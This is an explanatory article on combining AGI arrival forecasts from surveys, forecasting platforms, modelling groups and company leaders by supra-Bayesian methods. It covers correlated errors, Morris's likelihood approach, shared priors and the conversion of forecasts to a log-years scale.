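# Supra-Bayesian aggregation of AGI timeline forecasts as correlated signals

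## AGI arrival forecasts and the problem of shared errors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, though there is no agreed threshold. AI researchers forecast its arrival in surveys, amateurs and professionals enter predictions on forecasting websites, modelling groups extrapolate from trends in computing power and software, and the heads of AI companies offer their own dates. Their central estimates run from next year to the middle of the century. Anyone who reads them all has to decide what date to believe and how sure to be of it.

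A *supra-Bayesian* is a decision-maker who treats other people's forecasts as evidence, much as a doctor treats the results of several tests, and updates on them using the rules of probability. Peter Morris, Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen developed the method from the 1970s onwards for problems unrelated to AI. The arithmetic is manageable, but accounting for shared errors is difficult. Forecasters may all be too early or too late for the same reason, and ten forecasts that share a mistake provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Nobody appears to have published a full supra-Bayesian analysis of AGI timelines, so a worked example has to use invented numbers for how reliable the forecasters are.

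### Who forecasts AGI, and when they expect it

A *source* is anything that issues a forecast of AGI's arrival, such as a survey, a forecasting platform, a panel, a modelling group or a company insider. The most useful forecast is an *arrival distribution*, which divides 100% of probability among the years in which AGI, under a stated definition, might first exist. The *median* is the date that AGI is as likely to come before as after. The *spread* is the width of the distribution. Forecasters often give it as a pair of quartiles, the dates with a quarter of the probability before the first and a quarter after the second. Someone who gives a median of 2035 with quartiles of 2034 and 2036 is claiming to know much more than someone who gives the same median with quartiles of 2029 and 2070.

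The largest body of opinion comes from AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran their latest big survey in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It was still the most recent large survey of experts when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the think tank RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its panellists every month. They include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions. The panel's AGI dates, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert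 put the chance of that at only 80%.

Forecasting platforms draw on anyone who chooses to take part. Metaculus combines individual predictions into a community forecast, and about 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of what the site calls the first general AI system. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a market in which traders bet play money on the year an AI will pass a long, adversarial Turing test with expert-level judges. Manifold's headline number needs care because it is a mean, not a median. The site multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results, so a small chance of a very late date makes the figure later. When the headline stood at 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. By spring 2026 the headline had moved to 2046. Since traders treat 2049 as covering every later year too, a mean that late implies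 that most of the probability is on the last years in the range. The 2046 figure differs so much from the earlier one that it deserves little weight.

The earliest dates come from people close to the technology. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes regular forecasts from its own models. Its November 2026 edition, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. The second milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems, which makes their dates hard to ignore,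 but they also have investors to please, so it is hard to take those dates at face value.

| Source | What has to arrive | When they forecast it | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, as Sarma and colleagues report it | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Affordable commercial AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all desk work | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
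| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | First "general AI system", under the site's own criteria | About mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| Manifold | AI that passes a demanding Turing test | Spring 2026 | 2046 (a mean) |
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
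| Some leaders of frontier AI laboratories, as Sarma and colleagues report them | AGI, loosely defined | Early 2026 | One to four years away |

The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts differ in more than their medians. The middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036 on Metaculus and from 2039 to 2065 among LEAP's experts, so the two ranges do not overlap.

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the target from machines that outperform humans at every task to the full automation of labour moved the median from 2047 to 2116. On Metaculus, the median for a "weakly general" AI is September 2027, three years earlier than for the stronger version. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a forecasting platform needs checkable criteria, and that these narrower targets probably make its dates earlier than a survey's. Yet they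 still find much disagreement among people who share a definition, an employer and the same data. Forecasts also differ in age. The AI Impacts answers are three years old, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds within three months. Before that change, even the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

### How evidence adds up, and how it fails to

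A *prior* is what someone believes before a piece of evidence comes in. *Bayes' theorem* is the rule for revising it. In its handiest form it works on odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive before 2035, which means odds of 1 to 1. A survey then forecasts arrival before 2035. Surveys of this kind give that forecast 80% of the time when AGI will arrive by then and 40% of the time when it will not. The forecast is twice as likely in the first case, so the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Next, an equally reliable forecasting platform gives the same forecast. If its errors are independent of the survey's, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80%. A third source of the same kind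 would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%.

Suppose the platform's users copied the survey. The platform would then have agreed with the survey whether or not AGI was close, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 67%.

Real sources presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that once the survey has forecast an early date, the platform forecasts one too 90% of the time when the early date is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Taken alone, the platform can be as reliable as before, forecasting an early date 80% of the time when AGI is near and 40% of the time when it is not. But for someone who has already seen the survey, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, about 1.13, so the platform's forecast raises the probability only from 67% to 69%.

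Applying the same idea to forecasts of a date instead of a yes or no requires two more terms. A source's *error* is its central forecast minus the true value. For example, if AGI arrives in 2035 and a platform's median was 2031, the error is −4 years. The *error correlation* between two sources measures how much they tend to miss in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that one source's error doesn't help predict the other's, while a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly.

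We can't infer the correlation between forecasters' errors from how close their dates are. A survey that gives 2047 and a platform that gives 2031 can share an error. If both groups habitually underrate new technology, both dates will tend to be too late, though by different amounts. Two forecasters can also reach the same year by separate and sound reasoning. Error correlation is a tendency across many forecasts, and the obvious way to measure it is to compare many forecasts with their outcomes, but AGI will first arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses, and it is probably the worst of them for estimating error correlation.

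### What averaging leaves out

Most people who combine forecasts instead take some kind of average, usually one of two kinds. The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities that the sources give to each outcome. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the sources' probability densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product to total 100%. If one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, then with equal weights the linear pool yields 35% and the logarithmic pool 29%.

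Neither formula has a term for dependence between sources. Suppose five forecasters submit the same arrival distribution, with a median of 2035. If the weights sum to one, both pools return that distribution unchanged, whether the five worked independently from separate evidence or four of them copied the fifth. A supra-Bayesian would distinguish these cases, because five people who reach the same answer from different evidence should make the reader more confident than any one of them is, while four copies add no information.

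An analyst can partly correct for shared errors by reducing the weights of sources that seem to follow one another, which helps with the median. But the pooling method doesn't determine how much to reduce them, and whatever the weights, agreement among the five sources will not narrow the spread of the pooled forecast.

### When different methods count as independent evidence

The RAND review shows why shared errors matter. One of its main findings is that forecasts have moved earlier across the board, and its figures show a large shift. The AI Impacts median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Compute-centric models, which estimate when developers will have enough computing power to match some benchmark such as the human brain, also moved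 earlier. Ajeya Cotra's influential version put the median near 2050 in 2020, and later analyses with updated trends put it around 2030. Sarma and colleagues conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", but they add that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates back and that all the methods have serious limitations.

A platform's median forecast can temporarily move against its long-run trend. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the community median was April 2030 in early 2025, about 2033 in early 2026, and late 2030 around the middle of that year. The long-run trend toward earlier dates is clear enough, but a reader who compared only the early 2025 and early 2026 medians would have reported a shift toward later dates.

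The forecasting methods differ, since answering a questionnaire is very different from fitting a curve to computing budgets. But the shift toward earlier dates counts as several pieces of evidence only if the methods' *errors* are independent, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose AGI is in fact forty years away and the surveyed researchers have mistakenly moved their forecasts earlier. If errors are independent, their mistake does not make a similar one on Metaculus, or in the compute models, any more likely.

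The condition can fail when a single public event moves everybody. For example, a company releases a startling new model, and researchers shorten their timelines at the next survey, platform users shorten theirs within days, and modellers revise their assumptions about progress. They are right to do so if the model is a sign that AGI is near, but if it is a dead end that happens to look impressive, they are all wrong for the same reason. In both cases the reader has close to a single observation, the release, received through three channels. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often jump to shorter timelines after major releases, and that repeated surveys can pick up experts' reactions to such events.

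Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reach their 2027 forecast by several methods, some of which share evidence. Most of the methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. One keeps only those runs of their main model that match an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Another method extends a graph, from Anthropic, of how much of the company's research work AI has automated. Both methods depend on conditions inside Anthropic, so if progress there is unusual or hard to measure from outside, both could give dates that are too early. The forecasters acknowledge this dependence and name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind.

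None of this makes the RAND finding wrong. In the invented example above, a second source that mostly followed the first still moved the reader from 67% to 69%, and a common shift across partly dependent methods can strengthen the case for early arrival in the same modest way. The much bigger step, to 80% and then to 89%, requires independent errors, and nothing in the review establishes that the errors are independent enough to justify it. The authors recognize a similar problem in their own drafting. They had three companies' language models draft most of their text, and they write that they stayed alert to possible blind spots that the models shared. A reader of AGI forecasts has to consider whether the forecasters share blind spots too, and estimate how strongly their errors are correlated.

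Combining the forecasts produces two outputs. The *combined median* is the date by which the reader should consider AGI as likely as not to have arrived, given all the forecasts. The *combined spread* is how much uncertainty should remain around that date. Correlation between the forecasts' errors helps determine how much weight each source deserves in the median, and it limits how much a large number of forecasts can narrow the spread.

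## Treating each forecast as evidence: Morris's rule

The yes-or-no example above assumed that a survey forecasts an early date 80% of the time when AGI is near and 40% of the time when it isn't. There is no record of resolved AGI forecasts from which to estimate those two figures. In the 1970s, the decision analyst Peter Morris argued that the person using the forecast should supply such figures.

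### A forecast as the result of an experiment

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented his scheme as the first theory of expert advice fully consistent with the subjectivist view of probability, on which a probability is somebody's degree of belief. Valsecchi (2008) explains in the survey *Learning from Experts* that the scheme's central idea is to treat consulting an expert like running an experiment. The experimenter doesn't know the result in advance and, once it comes in, asks how probable it was under each hypothesis. Users of a forecasting platform see their forecast as a summary of what they know, but the supra-Bayesian treats it as an instrument reading and interprets it according to how the instrument behaves.

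The calculation starts from the supra-Bayesian's own prior over arrival dates. The forecasts are the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of hearing exactly those forecasts if AGI were to arrive on a given date, and the supra-Bayesian needs one for every possible date. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 100%, gives the *posterior*, which is what the supra-Bayesian should believe afterwards. For an arrival date $t$ and forecasts $f_1$ to $f_n$:

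$$p(t \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) \;\propto\; p(t)\times L(f_1,\dots,f_n \mid t)$$

For simplicity, suppose AGI is certain to arrive in the 2030s, 2040s or 2050s, and one forecaster has named an early date.

| | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of hearing this forecast if AGI arrives then | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Product | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Posterior | 43% | 43% | 14% |

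The figures in the second row are answers to separate questions, so they don't have to add up to 100%, although here they do. Because the supra-Bayesian has probabilities for what a forecaster will say, they can also work out before asking how much the answer would be worth to a decision. Morris's 1974 paper covers this for single experts and for panels.

### What the likelihood has to contain

Morris assesses the likelihood with a thought experiment. If an honest clairvoyant revealed that AGI will arrive in 2035, what would you expect Metaculus to be forecasting today? What if the clairvoyant had said 2060? The more your answer changes, the more informative you think the forecast is, and the further it should move you from your prior. Valsecchi describes the likelihood as the decision-maker's model of the expert, and it has to include everything the decision-maker believes about the expert's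 errors.

One such belief concerns bias. If a source usually gives dates five years too early, a median of 2031 is most probable when AGI will arrive in 2036, so the likelihood should peak at 2036. Another concerns precision, since a source that often misses by twenty years could easily have said 2031 whether the true date was 2030 or 2045. *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion* (Ouchi, 2004) describes two simple models by Mosleh and Apostolakis that cover both. In the additive model, the expert's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the decision-maker chooses the error's mean (the bias) and variance (the imprecision). In the multiplicative model, the error is a percentage of the true value.

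Both models assume that the experts' errors are independent. If they aren't, the likelihood has to cover all the forecasts jointly, which takes far more work. Suppose the supra-Bayesian records only which of the table's three decades contains each source's median. One source then requires six probabilities, two for each possible decade of arrival (the third follows from them), and ten independent sources require sixty. But ten sources can produce 59,049 different combinations of forecasts, and if the sources may depend on one another in any way, the supra-Bayesian has to assess about 177,000 probabilities.

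Nobody can do that, so every usable version of the method restricts the form that dependence can take. Ouchi mentions a procedure from Clemen and Winkler that builds the joint likelihood one source at a time. It starts with the chance of the survey's forecast given the date, then adds the chance of the platform's forecast given both the date and the survey's forecast, and continues in the same way for any other sources. Winkler's normal model is a ready-made likelihood that needs only a bias and a variance for each source and a correlation for each pair.

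Sources may also say things they don't believe. Valsecchi notes that the Bayesian literature usually assumes honest experts, whereas game theorists study experts with interests of their own. In one game-theoretic model Valsecchi surveys, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. They exaggerate their private information, because a correct forecast far from the crowd means sharing the prize with fewer people. A platform that rewards its top forecasters could plausibly have this problem, and dishonesty is a more obvious concern with the heads of AI companies. Morris's scheme can handle dishonesty in principle, because the likelihood concerns what a source would *say*, whatever it believes. If a chief executive would announce AGI within three years regardless of the evidence, the announcement is equally likely whatever the true date, and the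 posterior equals the prior.

### A shortcut for one calibrated forecaster

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that in one important case the supra-Bayesian can skip most of this work. If the forecaster is *calibrated*, the forecaster's own arrival distribution can serve as the likelihood:

$$p(t \mid f) \;\propto\; f(t)\times p(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the forecaster's density, the probability per year they place around the date $t$. In the table above, a forecaster who gave the three decades 60%, 30% and 10% would supply the second row directly.

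If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and it arrives in 2035, the true date is at the 70th percentile of the forecast. The supra-Bayesian considers a forecaster calibrated if the true date is equally likely to fall at any percentile. Suppose the supra-Bayesian knows how wide the forecast will be but not where it will be centred. Moving the forecast earlier or later changes the percentile of the true date, and changes it fastest where the forecast's density at the true date is highest. Since all percentiles are equally likely, the chance of hearing a forecast centred at a particular place is proportional to that density, so the supra-Bayesian can use the density as the likelihood.

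The argument requires the forecaster to be equally reliable whatever the true date is, and the width of the forecast to carry no information about that date. AGI forecasts seem to break the second condition. The LEAP experts' distribution is later than the Metaculus one and about three times as wide. People who expect AGI later also tend to be less precise about when, so a wide forecast is some evidence of a late date, even without its median. The posterior also depends on the choice of scale. Multiplying the same prior and forecast as densities over calendar years gives a different result from multiplying them as densities over the logarithm of the years remaining, because a forecaster's errors can't behave uniformly on both scales.

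If the prior is *flat*, favouring no value on the scale in use, the rule returns the forecaster's distribution unchanged. If the forecaster is not calibrated, the supra-Bayesian has to multiply by a third term, a calibration function, which gives how likely the truth is to land at each percentile of the forecast. For an overconfident forecaster this function is high at both ends and low in the middle, because the truth lands in the tails more often than the forecaster expects. Multiplying by it widens the forecast by moving probability into the tails.

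### Several forecasters at once

With several forecasters the rule keeps the same form:

$$p(t \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) \;\propto\; C(t)\times f_1(t)\times\dots\times f_n(t)\times p(t)$$

The term $C(t)$ is the *joint calibration function*, which captures all the dependence between the forecasters. For each candidate date, it measures how plausible the supra-Bayesian finds the combination of forecast errors that date would imply. Suppose a survey has a median of 2047 and a platform has a median of 2031. If AGI arrives in 2039, the platform was too early and the survey too late. A supra-Bayesian who thinks the two usually miss in the same direction will find that combination implausible, so $C$ is low at 2039. If AGI arrives in 2060, both were too early, which is more plausible, so $C$ is higher. Compared with multiplying the densities alone, including $C(t)$ moves probability from dates between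 the forecasts to dates outside them, which widens the posterior.

If the forecasters are calibrated and independent, $C$ is the same for every date and drops out. Ouchi describes Morris's experts as independent, but this is true only in that special case. Morris also proved that a panel's forecasts can always be combined into a single composite distribution, which measures the information they jointly contain, and that the supra-Bayesian should treat this composite as the forecast of one calibrated expert. However, computing the composite requires $C$, and this result doesn't help find it.

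### Three forecasts of 40%

Multiplying forecasts together can give a badly wrong answer if the forecasters and the reader started with the same prior. Suppose three forecasters and a reader all initially gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Each forecaster has since learned something and now says 40%. What probability should the reader now give?

Suppose each forecaster starts at 20% and has tried an unreleased AI system. If AGI will arrive by 2030, a trial goes well two times in three. If it won't, a trial goes well one time in four. By Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who sees a good trial moves to 40%, and one who sees a bad trial drops to 10%. A third of all trials go well, so the average forecast is still 20%, as it must be when forecasters update correctly.

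The naive calculation multiplies the reader's prior odds by each forecaster's stated odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 40% means odds of about 0.67:

$$0.25\times 0.67^3 \approx 0.074, \text{ or } 7\%$$

Three people doubled their estimates, yet the reader's estimate fell by almost two thirds. One forecaster alone would have lowered it to 14%. The calculation treats each 40% forecast as evidence against early arrival because it is below 50%, as though the forecasters had started at 50% and moved down. It also counts the original 20% four times, once as the reader's prior and once in each forecast.

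Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, work out what to do instead. They define an expert as someone who began with the same information and beliefs as the decision-maker and has since learned more. A decision-maker who hears from only one such expert should simply adopt the expert's probability, so a reader who hears a single forecast of 40% should move to 40%. With several experts, the decision-maker has to divide the shared prior out of each forecast before combining them. What remains is the *signal*, the information that the forecaster has added. Here each forecaster went from odds of 0.25 to odds of 0.67, so each signal multiplies the odds by 2.67, exactly the ratio between two chances in three and one in four. If the three trials were independent:

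$$0.25\times 2.67^3 \approx 4.7, \text{ or } 83\%$$

The answer is far above what any of the forecasters said because each of them has seen one good trial and the reader now knows of three. People often find this suspicious, but any of the forecasters would also say 83% after hearing about the other two trials.

If all three forecasters watched the same trial, they share one signal, and the reader should apply it only once. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

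Dawid and colleagues analyse the cases in between for two experts whose signals are normally distributed and partly correlated. Extending their formula to three equally well-informed forecasters, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of signals, gives about 52%. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes most of the gain from 40% to 83%.

Averaging gives 40% in all of these cases. Dawid and colleagues prove that, for two experts as they define the term, an ordinary weighted average (with positive weights that add up to one and no term for the prior) is consistent with the laws of probability only if the experts always agree.

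The correction depends heavily on where the forecasters began. If the reader and all three forecasters started at 10%, and the forecasters moved independently to 40%, the reader's updated probability would be 96%. A shared starting point of 30% gives 62%, and one of 50% gives 23%, because the forecasters have then moved down to reach 40%. Sources of AGI forecasts rarely publish their starting points. A survey reports what researchers believe now, with all their background assumptions mixed in, and few respondents could say what they would have believed without the evidence of the last few years. A source's earlier forecast might serve as a rough starting point, provided that the reader's prior dates from the same time and leaves out everything learned since.

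### The 1986 dispute over Morris's axioms

Morris (1983) tried another way to avoid the difficulty of assessing a likelihood. He proposed axioms that any reasonable method of combining probabilities should satisfy, and derived a rule from them. Three years later, *Management Science* published four papers in response, along with an introduction by Winkler titled *Expert Resolution* and a rejoinder from Morris.

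Of the four, Schervish's (1986) *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments* was the most damaging to the axioms themselves. It showed that they contradict one another, so no rule can satisfy them all. Lindley (1986), in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, blamed one axiom, which makes the discrete and continuous cases conflict.

The three decades in the table show how a conflict of this kind can arise. Multiplying the prior by the forecaster's 60%, 30% and 10% gave the 2030s a probability of 43%. If the question is only whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s or after them, the reader's prior for the 2030s is 20% and the forecaster's probability is 60%, so multiplying the odds gives 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Merging the two later decades lowers the probability of the 2030s by 16 percentage points, even though nobody's opinion has changed.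 The reader can avoid this by working with likelihoods throughout. The prior makes the 2040s and 2050s equally probable, so the chance of hearing this forecast if AGI comes after the 2030s is the average of 30% and 10%, which is 20%. The forecast is then three times as likely if AGI arrives in the 2030s, and the answer is 43% again.

Clemen (1986) made the criticism that matters most for AGI forecasts, which is that Morris's rule does not account for the decision-maker's beliefs about how the expert's assessment depends on the decision-maker's own. Clemen traced this to calibration, because calibrating the expert's information properly requires the decision-maker to take on the task that the axioms were supposed to avoid. The shared 20% prior is a simple case of such dependence. The statistician Simon French invented an extreme case, the perfect yes-man, an expert who only repeats the decision-maker's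 opinion. A decision-maker at 20% learns nothing from hearing a yes-man say "20%", but multiplying the odds would lower their forecast to 6%.

French (1986) went further and doubted that calibration can usefully be defined without reference to a particular decision-maker. When an AGI forecaster has no track record to check, calling them calibrated mostly describes the reader's willingness to trust the forecast, and two readers can reasonably disagree.

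Morris replied in *Observations on Expert Aggregation*. Few people defended the axioms afterwards, but the dispute did not weaken the 1974 scheme. Ouchi reports Winkler as saying that Lindley, French and Schervish would all in principle favour modelling the experts and applying Bayes' theorem. They objected to the attempt to avoid the modelling.

### Whose prior?

A common complaint about this approach is that its answer depends on the reader's prior. In the example with three independent trials, the forecasts multiply any reader's odds by about 19. A reader who started at 5% ends at 50%, and one who started at 50% ends at 95%, so they are still 45 percentage points apart after hearing the forecasts. Someone who wanted to know what the experts collectively think about AGI might fairly feel that neither number is an answer.

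The usual reply is that this person's problem differs from that of a group seeking consensus. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews work on both forming a consensus and using experts. When a group of equals has to agree on a common opinion, no one's prior takes precedence, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whose to use. But when one decision-maker consults several experts, the decision-maker has to act on the result and is the one whose beliefs need revising. For that case Genest and Zidek, French and Lindley all recommend Bayesian updating. A government deciding how fast to prepare for AGI, or a student choosing a career, is in this position.

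The reply is right, but it doesn't make the prior less important, and shared evidence makes the prior more important. With six independent good trials instead of three, the same two readers would end at 95% and 99.7%, and their priors would hardly matter. If all the forecasters had watched the same single trial, the readers would end at 12% and 73%, further apart than they began. AGI sources share much of their evidence, so two careful readers with different priors can study the same forecasts and still disagree widely. An analyst who publishes a combined forecast can help by stating the factor (19 in this example) separately from the prior, so that readers can apply it to their own priors.

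Readers also have to make sure that their prior doesn't already reflect the forecasts they are combining. Anyone interested enough to combine AGI forecasts has probably been reading them for years, and an opinion formed by following Metaculus depends on its forecasts. Dawid and colleagues suggest that decision-makers with information of their own treat themselves as one more expert on the panel, and use as the common prior whatever everyone believed before their information diverged. For AGI, that means trying to reconstruct what one would have thought before seeing any of the forecasts, which is hard to do honestly.

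## Preparing AGI forecasts for the model: scale, definition and bias

Winkler's normal model needs a central forecast and an error variance from each source, and all the sources must forecast the same event and count from the same day. Published AGI forecasts don't come in this form. LEAP's experts gave three dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, Metaculus has its own checklist for what counts as AGI, and some company leaders have given only a rough range of years. A supra-Bayesian has to convert them all before applying any correlation, and some of the judgements this requires change the result by years.

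### Log-years

A normal distribution describes waiting times poorly because it is symmetric and has no lower limit. When the LEAP experts answered in spring 2026, their median forecast for AGI was 2050 (24 years away), with a lower quartile of 2039 (13 years away) and an upper quartile of 2065 (39 years away). The upper quartile is 15 years from the median, but the lower quartile is only 11. A normal curve fitted to these figures in calendar years has a standard deviation of about 19 years and gives an 11% chance that AGI had arrived before the experts answered.

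Taking logarithms fixes most of this. A forecast in *log-years* is the natural logarithm of the number of years from a reference date, here 6 December 2026, to the arrival of AGI. Equal distances on this scale are equal ratios, so going from 5 years to 10 is the same step as going from 20 to 40. A source that forecasts half the true wait therefore makes as large an error as one that forecasts double. The scale also prevents any forecast from falling below zero years. This is the multiplicative error model described earlier, rewritten so that errors add.

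The logarithms of 13, 24 and 39 are 2.56, 3.18 and 3.66. The quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so for the LEAP experts:

$$\sigma \approx \frac{3.66-2.56}{1.35} \approx 0.81$$

One standard deviation of 0.8 log-years means multiplying or dividing by about 2.2. With a median of 24 years, that gives a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives in 11 to 53 years. Counting from December 2026 instead of the survey date takes seven months off each figure and raises the standard deviation only to 0.84.

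The fit is imperfect: on the log scale the lower quartile is now slightly further from the median than the upper one, and the fitted curve puts 8% of its probability after 2100, which the question excluded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the gamma distribution for quantities that have a lower limit but no upper one. A gamma curve with nearly the same quartiles gives a 5% chance of a wait longer than about 72 years, compared with about 92 years for the log-normal curve. When experts give only three dates, the analyst has to guess the tails, as Murphy and colleagues warn. Copula models can keep whichever skewed shape the analyst prefers.

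Changing the scale also changes which forecast looks more precise. LEAP's range is much wider than Metaculus's in calendar years. But measured from mid-2026, Metaculus's upper quartile was about six times as far away as its lower quartile, while LEAP's was about three times as far. The standard deviation is about 1.3 log-years for Metaculus and 0.8 for LEAP, so the Metaculus forecast is less precise relative to the length of the wait.

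The log scale exaggerates small differences between very short forecasts, treating the difference between one month and two as equal to the difference between 20 years and 40. Moving the reference date six months later hardly affects a forecast of 24 years, but it cuts a forecast of one year in half. Anyone combining very short forecasts should check that a small change in the reference date doesn't substantially change the result.

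### Whether AGI arrives, and when

No number of log-years stands for "never", and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 leaves that possibility out. Let $\pi$ be the probability of arrival before 2100 and $F(t)$ the probability of arrival by date $t$ if AGI arrives before 2100. Then:

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = \pi \times F(t)$$

With $\pi$ at the median expert's 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when $F(t)$ reaches 62.5%, which happens in 2057 on the fitted curve, about 31 years after the survey. The upper quartile moves much further, from 2065 to the 2090s. A source with $\pi$ below 50% would have no median before 2100.

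The 2057 figure is approximate, both because of the curve and because it combines the median answers to two questions, 80% and 2050, which may have come from different experts. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100, and if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. Multiplying the medians is safe if the experts who are more doubtful that AGI will arrive also expect it later if it does. That seems plausible, but only the individual answers could confirm it. An analyst who has them should multiply each expert's two probabilities and then take the median of the results.

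The simplest approach is to combine the sources' answers to the two questions separately. The reader can pool the probabilities of arrival before 2100 using the odds calculation for yes-or-no forecasts, pool the conditional dates in log-years, and then multiply the combined probability by the combined distribution of dates. For example, a 90% chance of arrival before 2100, with a conditional median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 log-years, gives an overall median of just over 11 years. This method assumes that a source's conditional dates carry no information about whether AGI will come at all. That can't be quite right, since a forecaster who expects a wait of seventy years probably has reasons that also count against arrival.

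All the sources need the same cut-off year. Metaculus doesn't ask about "never", but in early 2025 its forecasters put 1.7% of their probability after 2199. Their chance of AGI before 2100 was therefore at most about 98%, and the exact figure has to come from the full probability curve. The dates from Lifland and colleagues are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so a reader who thinks one is possible has to judge how likely it is and how long it would last, then move some of the probability to later dates.

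### Dates that have already passed

Old forecasts put probability on dates that have since passed. The same early 2025 Metaculus forecast had a median of April 2030 and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. If no system had met the site's criteria by 6 December 2026, more than a quarter of the forecast's probability had been ruled out by then. The remedy is to remove that part and scale up the rest to total 100%.

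If we interpolate between the quartiles on a log scale, about 27% of the old forecast's probability was on dates that have already passed. The new median splits the remaining 73% in half. It is the 63rd percentile of the old forecast, which falls in about 2033. The new quartiles are about 2029 and 2043. The median wait from December 2026 is between six and seven years.

The forecast has moved three years later without anyone reconsidering it, and a published median can shift in the same way. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the Metaculus median and lower quartile each rose by two years in the year to February 2026. If 15% of the early 2025 probability fell within the following twelve months, a year without AGI would by itself have moved the median from April 2030 to late 2031, so much of the rise may not reflect a loss of confidence.

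Deleting lapsed dates from an old forecast doesn't update it for later news. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 gave a median of 2047, then 24 years away and now about 20. Few of them can have put much probability on the years since, so deleting those years changes little, and their information is still out of date. Moving their median earlier to reflect recent progress would count that progress twice, because the newer forecasts in the collection already reflect it. It is better to keep the date and give the survey a larger error variance.

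### Four definitions of AGI

Most sources forecast slightly different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question has a detailed performance threshold and a cost limit, and it defines the arrival date as the year in which more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists. The table compares the other forecast targets with this one.

| Target | What has to happen | Compared with LEAP's AGI |
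|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful desk tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | – |
| Metaculus's general AI | One system meets four conditions, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Earlier, because it needn't master every occupation; later, because it needs some robotic skill |
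| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Later, because it includes physical tasks |
| AI Futures' superhuman AI researcher | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | Earlier, because it covers one profession |
| AI Futures' top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | Later, because the standard is higher; earlier, because no panel has to agree |

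Definitions can vary even within a single source. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its target as beating "top human performance", which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

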